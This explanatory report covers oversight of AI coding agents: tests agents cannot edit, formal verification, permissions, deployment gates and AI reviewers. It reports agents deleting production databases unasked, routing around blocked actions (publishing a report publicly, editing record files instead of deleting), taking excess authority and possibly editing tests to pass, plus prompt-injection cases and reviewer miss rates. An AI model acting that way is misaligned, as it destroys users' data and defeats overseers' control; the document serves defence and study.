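If one change in five is wrong, and the tests pass 30 per cent of wrong changes and 95 per cent of sound ones, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to about 7. If the agent can make any change pass, both pass rates are 100 per cent and the chance of a fault stays at 20 per cent, so the test result is a formality, just like an unread approval.

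An agent must not control the tests used to judge its work, and a person should review changes to those tests separately. The agent can still write its own tests to guide its work, but the tests a change must pass before it can be merged should run on a machine the agent can't alter, from a copy it can't edit. The same protection must cover the files that list which tests to run, the sample data and the settings that define a pass, because an agent that can edit the list could remove a test it would otherwise fail.

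Keeping a few tests hidden from the agent makes it much harder for the agent to write code that passes only by detecting the tests. But the agent will need to know that something failed, and repeated attempts can gradually reveal what a hidden test contains.

Reviewing a changed test separately is usually quick, because the important part is often a single line. If the expected display goes from 14.05 to 09.05, someone who knows how the railway publishes its times can see the mistake without reading the code. The same line would be easy to miss in a large diff. Of the merged pull requests that Amplifying tracked, between 17.5 and 42.5 per cent touched tests, depending on the agent, so the extra step would apply to a minority of changes.

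Reviewers can also check whether the tests detect faults. For a bug fix, they can run the agent's new test on the old code, where it should fail. If it passes, it doesn't detect the bug. They can also introduce faults on purpose, for example by shifting every departure by an hour, and see whether any test fails. This resembles planting false requests among real ones to measure an approver's detection rate, except that fatigue doesn't affect tests and software can plant hundreds of faults overnight.

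This separation can delay new features. Each one needs new tests, and if only people can write the tests that count, the agent will often have to wait. A company could let a second agent write the tests from the original request without seeing the first agent's code. Both agents may still misread the request in the same way, especially if they use the same model, so a person should at least check the tests' expected results.

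### When software can prove that code is correct

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every case, where tests cover only a sample. Someone writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of a proof that the code meets the specification. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. It doesn't matter if the model makes things up while writing the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

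Until recently, formally verifying a single program took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for a crash, but can't try every input. Claude turned the tests' implied expectation that nothing should crash into a specification, and proved that it held for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

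The work took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed. Anthropic sells Claude, but these results depend less on the company's word than most company reports do, because it has published some of the proofs and anyone can run the checker on them.

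No one will ever read all 180 million lines, and no one needs to, because people can review the specification and the assumptions behind it instead. In this project, the specification required the program to finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The assumptions included a model of a RISC-V processor, a model of the Linux operating system, and a program that does one thing at a time. A library can meet this specification under these assumptions and still give wrong answers, or fail in a program that runs several tasks at once.

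Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break an implicit rule about how software should behave and rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. For example, a ticket website doesn't crash when it shows one passenger another's booking. If nobody has written down that passengers may see only their own bookings, no test or proof will check it.

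People may have to read much less than the full proof. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind report using AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. At 500 lines an hour, the trusted part would take 52 hours to read and the proof more than six years of full working weeks. Specifications are denser than ordinary code, so 52 hours is surely too low, but a team could still read the trusted part.

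Specifications are also hard to read closely. A rule that the website must display a valid time of day sounds sensible, but a website that shows noon for every train would satisfy it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited 161 problems used to test whether AI can write verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them. People had prepared those problems specifically to measure verification, so a busy company should expect mistakes in its own specifications too.

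Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point from commercial experience: as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Their employer sells help with that choice, but the audit independently supports the point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different guarantees. An approver who sees the phrase on a pull request should ask which property the proof covers.

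For the ticket company, proofs would be most useful for short rules whose breach would be serious, such as "no request returns a booking that belongs to another customer". They would help least with a page layout or the wording of an apology, because writing the specification would require settling the same question a reviewer would have to judge.

### Ranking four changes

Suppose the ticket company's agent submits four pull requests in one morning. The first corrects a spelling mistake, the second adds a feature that lets passengers choose a seat, the third changes how long customers stay logged in, and the fourth adds a database migration, a program that converts stored data to a new format. The table ranks them by how much review they need.

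| Change | Lines | Harm if it is wrong | Review before merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | 1 | Customers read a wrong word | Automated checks; a person samples a few each week |
| Seat selection | 375 | Some bookings fail until the team switches it off | One developer reads the expected results, then the diff |
| Login duration | 6 | Strangers may get into customers' accounts | Two people, one with security expertise |
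| Database migration | 20 | Two million bookings may have the wrong time | Two people, after a rehearsal on a copy of the data |

The number of lines is a poor guide to the order. In the login code, changing one "and" to "or" could let in anyone who has either the right email address or the right password. Every test that logs in with correct details would still pass. The reviewers need to see tests showing that the website refuses a wrong password, an expired session and another customer's account number. They also need to think like an attacker, which a developer who builds good seat maps may never have practised.

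The migration comes last because its main risk lies in the stored data, which the diff doesn't show. Its 20 lines convert every stored departure to universal time, and the code may be correct. But if an earlier system had already stored 30,000 old bookings in universal time, the migration will wrongly shift those times. The reviewers can check for this by running the migration on a copy of the database and counting trains that now leave at impossible hours. If they discover the problem only after the migration has run in production, restoring the earlier code will leave the wrong times in place, and restoring last night's backup will erase today's bookings.

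A mistake in the login code can also do permanent harm, because the team can't undo the disclosure of private data. It can at least stop further unauthorized access in minutes by restoring the old code. A hospital, for which disclosure is the worse outcome, might reasonably put the login change last.

The company can afford this much attention for risky changes if it gives less to the others. In a week with 40 text corrections, 10 features, two login changes and one migration, it might spend:

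- 10 minutes on a sample of five corrections
- 45 minutes on each feature, or 7.5 hours in all
- an hour from each of two people on each login change, or 4 hours
- three hours from each of two people on the migration, or 6 hours

The total is 17 hours and 40 minutes. Split equally among the 53 changes, that would be 20 minutes each, which is far too much for a spelling correction and far too little for a migration.

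As with email, software rather than the agent should assign the level of review, based on which files a change touches. Even a text correction needs a person's review if it alters the refund terms, because those commit the company just as an email does. If one pull request contains both a spelling correction and a change to the login code, all of it should get the stricter review, or the agent should split it in two. Otherwise a reviewer who opens a pull request titled "Fix typo" may check only the spelling and miss the login change.

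## Permissions and deployment gates

A permission is an approval that someone gives once, in advance, for a whole class of actions, ideally with time to think about it. Similarly, the ticket company decides once that every change to its login code needs two reviewers, instead of deciding separately for each change.

Suppose a developer spends ten minutes deciding whether an agent may run the project's tests, and the agent then runs them 2,000 times. Answering a separate request for each run, at 33 seconds per request, would have taken about 18 hours. But a careless standing permission lets through every harmful action of that kind until somebody withdraws it, rather than the single action a careless approval would allow.

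Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. With a standing permission, people exercise their judgment when they grant it rather than each time the agent uses it. AWS therefore advises companies to limit each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and to make it easy to revoke. For high-risk actions, it recommends either giving no standing permission or requiring someone to reconfirm it at set intervals.

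### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Permission rules limit which actions a coding agent can start, and a sandbox limits what those actions can access on the computer. The agent's credentials, such as passwords and the access tokens programs use in their place, determine what it can do on other systems.

Restricting an agent's credentials protects more reliably than rules that match the text of a command, because the limit holds whichever command the agent tries. An email agent is safer with a connection that cannot delete for the same reason. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, warns customers that a leaked token "is only as dangerous as its scope".

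The table shows a short policy for the agent that works on the ticket website. As in Claude Code, the software checks the prohibitions first.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open files that hold passwords or keys | Forbid | The work doesn't require them, and nobody can undo a leak |
| Connect to the live database | Forbid | The agent can use a copy filled with invented customers |
| Merge a change, or edit this policy | Forbid | The agent could otherwise approve its own work |
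| Add or upgrade a library | Ask | A library brings in outside code |
| Contact a website that is not on a short list | Ask | Data could leave the company |
| Read and edit other files in the project folder | Allow | The team can restore earlier versions |
| Run the tests inside the sandbox | Allow | The agent does this constantly, and the sandbox contains the effects |
| Submit a pull request | Allow | The website stays the same until somebody merges it |
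| Anything else | Ask | Nobody has considered it yet |

Permission to run tests effectively lets an agent run any code, because the agent can write the tests. A test could open the password file or contact an outside server without using a forbidden command. The sandbox therefore has to enforce the limits on files and network access, and the test environment should hold no real passwords.

The agent also needs its own account. If it uses the developer's login, it can do anything the developer can, including merging changes and accessing the live database, even if the policy was meant to prevent those actions.

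### When a permission becomes a formality

A permission is a formality if the person would have granted it whether or not it covered harmful actions. Suppose an agent asks for the twentieth time that afternoon to run a small Python program, and the developer tells it to stop asking about Python. The developer has seen 20 harmless programs, but the new rule would also allow a program that uploads the customer list. The developer was tired and granted this permission as hastily as the earlier approvals, but it will still apply tomorrow when they are rested.

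Many Claude Code users have permissions like this. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed all commands that start a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. If all three figures are shares of active users, as the wording suggests, about 97 per cent of those who had written such a rule had written a nearly unlimited one.

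The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with checks bypassed.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff, who presumably understand the risks better than most users. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One settings file always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. They blame the sandbox for stopping even mundane network requests and simple scripts until the user approves them. Some users therefore switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox.

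Both companies published these observations while promoting AI reviewers as an alternative, and neither shows how much harm the broad rules caused. Bypassing the checks can be reasonable on a disposable computer that holds no passwords and can't reach anything important. The figures don't separate sessions on such computers from sessions on laptops that hold company secrets.

AWS advises against granting permissions that cover all future operations of a type, because they remove human oversight from every such operation. Software can also ignore the broadest permissions. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so those commands still go to the AI reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

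A company can find these broad rules by searching its developers' settings. For each one, it should ask which commands the developer was tired of approving and allow only those. If the developer only wanted the agent to run a code-formatting script, the company can allow just that script and should prevent the agent from editing it.

### Can anyone foresee what an agent will need?

One objection to advance permissions is that nobody knows what a task will require until the agent is doing it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*) point out that granting permissions when a user installs an app works only if the app's needs are known by then. An agent works out its method as it goes. Phones deal with this by requesting permission during use, but a phone app usually needs only a few things, such as the user's location, while an agent may need many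 pieces of data for one task.

The policy for the ticket website partly avoids this problem by requiring approval for anything it doesn't list. The company then only has to anticipate the common safe actions and the most dangerous ones. If the agent keeps asking for something harmless, the company can add a narrow permission for it. When the policy is too narrow, the agent interrupts people with requests that show which permissions are missing, but the company may not notice that the policy is too broad until something goes wrong.

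Wu and colleagues propose software that predicts a user's permission decisions. They asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations, and used the answers to train and test a prediction system. Its predictions matched people's decisions 85.1 per cent of the time, and its high-confidence predictions matched 94.4 per cent of the time. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the system was right 66.9 per cent of the time, but a record of one to four earlier tasks improved its accuracy considerably.

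Even at 94.4 per cent accuracy, 56 of every 1,000 predictions would be wrong, which is too many for medical records or card numbers. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether software can predict who would let an agent delete a database. Participants also often granted too much or too little access, and an accurate predictor would repeat those mistakes.

Another approach is to test whether the agent needs a permission. This can reveal that an attacker has added a harmful line to a project's instructions for coding agents. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the project's instructions also tell it to upload an archive to an outside server. The upload needs three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.

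Aletheia first runs the task with all three permissions, then runs it again from the same starting point with one removed, and repeats this for each permission. If the renamed function passes its tests in both the full and the restricted run, the task didn't need the missing permission. The software also confirms that each removal reduced the agent's access, since an agent with permission to read a whole folder could still read a file inside it after losing a separate permission for that file.

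Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the experiment and three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. But every run used the same small renaming task, which needs very little access, so excess permissions were unusually easy to spot. If an agent fails without a permission, the task doesn't necessarily need that permission, because the agent might have failed for another reason. A company also can't safely remove every permission that Aletheia marks as unnecessary. If an agent has two editing tools, Aletheia may mark each as unnecessary because the agent can use the other, but the agent still needs one of them.

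Developers can also train agents to use less access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often took more authority than the task required. It also describes a test of whether agents turn to a more powerful tool when a weaker one fails temporarily, and training reduced this behaviour. Like a written instruction, such training relies on the model to comply, so the company still needs limits that hold when the model gets it wrong.

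### From pull request to full release

Permissions limit what an agent can do while it works, and deployment gates control what happens to its code afterwards. Suppose the ticket company's agent has finished the seat selection feature and submitted a pull request.

The main code is on a protected branch, so the server rejects any change that doesn't arrive through an approved pull request. The agent's account can propose changes but can't merge them. The company should make no exception for administrators, because an agent that obtained an administrator's login could then merge changes without approval.

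The server then requires automated checks to pass, including the tests that the agent can't edit. Checks can also limit a change's side effects. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, a report from Google's research programme on software teams, suggests blocking any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

Next, a second person approves the change. This old rule is meant to prevent anyone from controlling a change from beginning to end. Agents create a loophole, because the server may record the agent as the author and let the developer who gave it the task approve the change as the second person. The company should count that developer as the author and require someone else's approval. Like any approval, it should lapse if the agent then alters the code.

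The merged feature then goes to a small share of customers, in what engineers call a canary release. Software might send one customer in 100, chosen at random, to the new version and everyone else to the old one. The team compares the two groups and increases the share, perhaps to 10 per cent, then 50, then 100.

Before the release starts, the team also decides what would end it, such as payments failing twice as often in the new version as in the old one. If that happens, software automatically returns everyone to the old version, which is called a rollback, without waiting for approval. An unnecessary rollback only delays the feature, but the fault could affect hundreds more customers if a necessary one had to wait for someone to wake up and approve it.

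### What a 1 per cent release saves

Suppose customers make r bookings an hour, a share s of them use the new version, a fault affects a share q of those bookings, and the company switches the new version off after t hours. The expected number of affected bookings is:

r × s × q × t

If there are 2,000 bookings an hour and the new version charges one customer in five twice, a full release that lasts 30 minutes will overcharge 200 people. A 1 per cent release over the same period will overcharge two, and an employee can ring both and refund them the same morning.

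A fault may take longer to find when it affects two customers instead of 200. But even if the company needed five hours to find it instead of 30 minutes, the small release would overcharge only 20 customers.

Rare faults are harder to detect. If the new version overcharges one customer in 50, a 1 per cent release produces ten bookings in half an hour, with only an 18 per cent chance that any of them goes wrong. Half an hour without errors is therefore a poor reason to extend the release to everyone. A 95 per cent chance of at least one error requires 149 bookings, according to the sampling formula used earlier for audits. That would take about seven and a half hours at a 1 per cent share, or 45 minutes at 10 per cent.

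To catch double charges, the company's software must also compare what each customer paid with the price of the ticket. A double charge doesn't crash the website, and the payment system may record it as two successful payments.

### What no rollback repairs

As with the login and migration changes, restoring the old code prevents further harm but can't undo a leak or correct stored data. A small release may not limit a leak much, because an attacker can keep opening new sessions until one reaches the faulty version.

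It also doesn't protect data that both versions share. If code running for 1 per cent of customers deletes a table of bookings, all customers lose their bookings, permanently if there is no backup. Creative work is vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a reported case in which an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished season.

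Other errors do their damage slowly. Suppose a new version rounds every refund down by a few cents and passes every stage of the release undetected. If an accountant notices three months later, restoring the old code will correct future refunds, but the company will still have to recalculate the past ones. It may also have used the wrong totals in its tax return.

A company has to deal with such harms before the release. It can deny the agent access to personal data, delay deletions so that someone can cancel them, and keep backups where the agent's account can't reach them. It also needs to practise restoring the backups. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40 per cent of respondents tested disaster recovery on their production infrastructure at least once a year.

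Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a change to the company's database tool. The tool used to offer to reset a database, which would delete all its data, and a developer could agree by typing a single letter. Prisma removed that offer, and the tool now refuses its most destructive commands when it detects an AI agent, until a human explicitly consents. This is safer than a one-letter prompt, but it only works if the tool detects the agent, and people can still come to consent out of habit.

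### Did approval boards reduce failures?

Long before AI agents, many companies sent software changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the development team that approves or rejects them. Research on these boards is old and concerns human teams, but it tested whether another layer of approval made releases safer.

The best-known results come from *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they report that teams needing outside approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed, and they concluded that it was worse than having no approval process.

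DORA's 2019 report reached a similar result. Respondents whose organisations required formal approval from a board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be among the low performers, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It did find support for the idea that approval could add risk by making teams release changes in larger batches. If a board meets every two weeks, a team may have to release 40 changes together instead of three or four a day. When something breaks, the team has 40 possible causes to examine.

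These are correlations in survey answers, so they can't establish that the boards caused the poor performance. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* notes that some companies introduced boards after a run of failed releases, so in those companies poor reliability may have led to the board. It dates the book's survey data to between 2014 and 2017. Octopus Deploy sells release automation software, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

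*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed records of more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes put to them, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes.

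Major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without review, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards were useless. A board that never refuses a change may still help by stopping two teams from changing the same system on the same night, but the FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. So did firms whose oversight arrangements had been in place for over a year, which suggests that oversight can help when people know how to use it.

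This research offers limited support for reserving approval for risky changes, as the ticket company does. *Chapter 7*, a set of anonymous study notes on *Accelerate*, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, while teams that relied on review by colleagues did better. Performance there includes speed as well as stability, so selective approval could still prevent a few very serious failures.

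DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends review by colleagues during development, automated checks, and extra scrutiny for changes that software flags as high-risk. It warns against treating all changes alike and against adding approvals after every failure. Forrester's *The New Change Management* also reports no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, but it found that effective change management in general was strongly associated with better availability.

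Agents increase the number of changes that an approval process has to handle. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase by reworking its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes. A board with the same members and the same weekly meeting would have had less than half as much time for each change.

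More changes can also mean more instability. In a summary of DORA's 2025 findings, Google Cloud says that AI adoption was still associated with less stable releases, and attributes this to weak testing, version control and feedback. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a similar warning from May 2026 that organisations adopting AI without mature systems and strong reviews amplify their existing problems.

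### Two agents that damaged live systems

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, gives the hosting company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

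While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to send a single command that deleted the database's storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's dashboard would have kept the deleted data for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted it immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

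Crane's company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses. In the post that The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* reproduces, Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete databases, and that the company would never have stored it if they had known. Abdelwahab accepts that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious. The person who granted this permission could not see what it covered, so their approval of deletion was a formality.

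A token that could only manage web addresses would have stopped the agent. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there. A token for a test project would therefore have protected the live database, but a token for the live project might not have. A sandbox that hid the token or blocked the network would also have stopped the agent. Reviewing the finished code would not have helped, because the agent deleted the database directly and never submitted a change.

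An approval request might have helped, since the command contained the word "volumeDelete". But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a hurried approver might not have realised that the volume held the live database. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the older route as well. An agent can still make the same mistake, but the customer now has time to undo it.

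The other case is disputed. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers at AWS let the company's Kiro agent make changes in mid-December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. A system customers use to track their cloud costs was disrupted for 13 hours. Amazon rejects the claim that its AI tools were to blame. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a republished news story, says Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change but this time had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

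If that description is right, two approvals were required, but the agent's access allowed it to act without them. Giving Kiro an account that could not delete a production environment would have prevented the outage. The production system could also have blocked the command until it had two approvals, whether a person or a program sent it.

In March 2026, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* reported that Amazon was adding a layer of approval because of failures in its retail business. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement for junior and mid-level engineers, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Either way, a senior engineer's sign-off on code changes would have done little to prevent the December outage if Kiro already had permission to delete the environment.

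## AI reviewers in place of people

Even careful permission rules won't cover every action an agent proposes. The ticket company's policy sends the uncovered actions to a person. Many products now send them to an AI reviewer instead, which decides without interrupting anyone. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked dangerous commands as reliably late in a session as early on.

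### How Anthropic's reviewer decides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described three ways of handling an agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, run immediately. Edits to files in the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, go to the AI reviewer unless the user's own rules already cover them.

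The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check, in which Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking. If this check flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides.

The reviewer works from a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as switching off logging or releasing code to production. Some blocks are absolute, while others are lifted if the user has asked for that exact action. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but Anthropic counts "force-push this branch" as consent.

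Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding the slow check, which reviews only the actions the fast check flags, cut that to 0.4 per cent.

The slow check also clears some actions that the fast one correctly flagged. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of agents overreaching, identified because an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The fast check missed 6.6 per cent of them, and the full process missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

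### Why it doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but software removes the agent's explanations. An agent that has misread its task might argue fluently that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, and a reviewer that read this might accept it.

The software also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, from the reviewer, because prompt injections usually arrive in them. Suppose instructions hidden in a page cause the agent to try to send a file of passwords to an outside address. The reviewer can still tell from the action and the user's messages that the user didn't ask for it. A separate filter scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attack.

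The AI reviewer was worse at catching overreach when Anthropic also gave it the agent's explanations and results. With only the actions to review, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

This design hides some important facts from the reviewer. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's reviewer can open files, so it can read a script before the agent runs it.

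### When the decision returns to a person

When an AI reviewer blocks an action, it doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent learns of the refusal and looks for a safer way to finish the task. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

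Users can also set permission rules that require their own approval. These rules match the text of a command, so Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning "git push" won't catch a push with an option between the two words.

The reviewer also treats a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when software condenses a long session. Yue's instruction to wait before deleting her email disappeared this way.

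### What the companies report

In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6 per cent. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the reviewer allowed.

By those counts, requiring both the AI reviewer and a tester to approve every command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

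In Anthropic's data from real work in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data, and a model graded the harm. The comparison could mislead if the software flagged the two modes at different rates. For example, if each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions, but the software flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in all, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the amount of serious harm was the same. Users also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing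 riskier work.

OpenAI's figures come from its own staff's use of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed to run outside the sandbox. The AI reviewer examined those 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

A refusal rate of 1 per cent doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right actions. OpenAI therefore tested it on artificial cases, where it refused 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2 per cent when OpenAI included other attacks, such as deleting or altering data, though the company considers most of those misses minor.

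Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak test the reviewer by giving it the same case repeatedly. If it allows the action six times and blocks it four times, they usually conclude that its instructions are too vague. Few companies could test a person this way, because a person would remember the case.

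Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack its reviewer. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against Codex with its reviewer.

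The second test is limited evidence about AI reviewers because Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With every permission check switched off, only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly after the test.

### Ordinary actions that nobody authorised

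AI reviewers do much worse in independent tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel jobs on a shared computer without saying whose. On these tasks, Claude Code let through 81 per cent of the actions that went too far.

Part of the problem was that 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer. Agents made these changes by editing files in the project folder, which Claude Code's rules allow without review. When an agent lacked the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that recorded what existed, which had the same effect. Of the actions it did examine, the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones.

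In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents proposed 143 actions outside the intended scope. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 (54 per cent), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80 per cent) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93 per cent).

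The reviewers also blocked 37, 31 and 10 per cent of the authorised actions respectively. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a higher share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. The differences could be due to chance, and the study found no clear evidence that any of the three could tell the two kinds of action apart.

In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files left over from experiments. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't specified this. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers added the limit to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

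This was typical, as 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the recorded actions without running them. The table shows the results. Its first column differs slightly from the figures above because it reports a fresh decision on each original request.

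| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, though reviewers usually have to accept more of one to reduce the other. Switching to a stronger model from the same company was no substitute. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one of 24, but only because the stronger model refused every request for the slow check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

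Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex.

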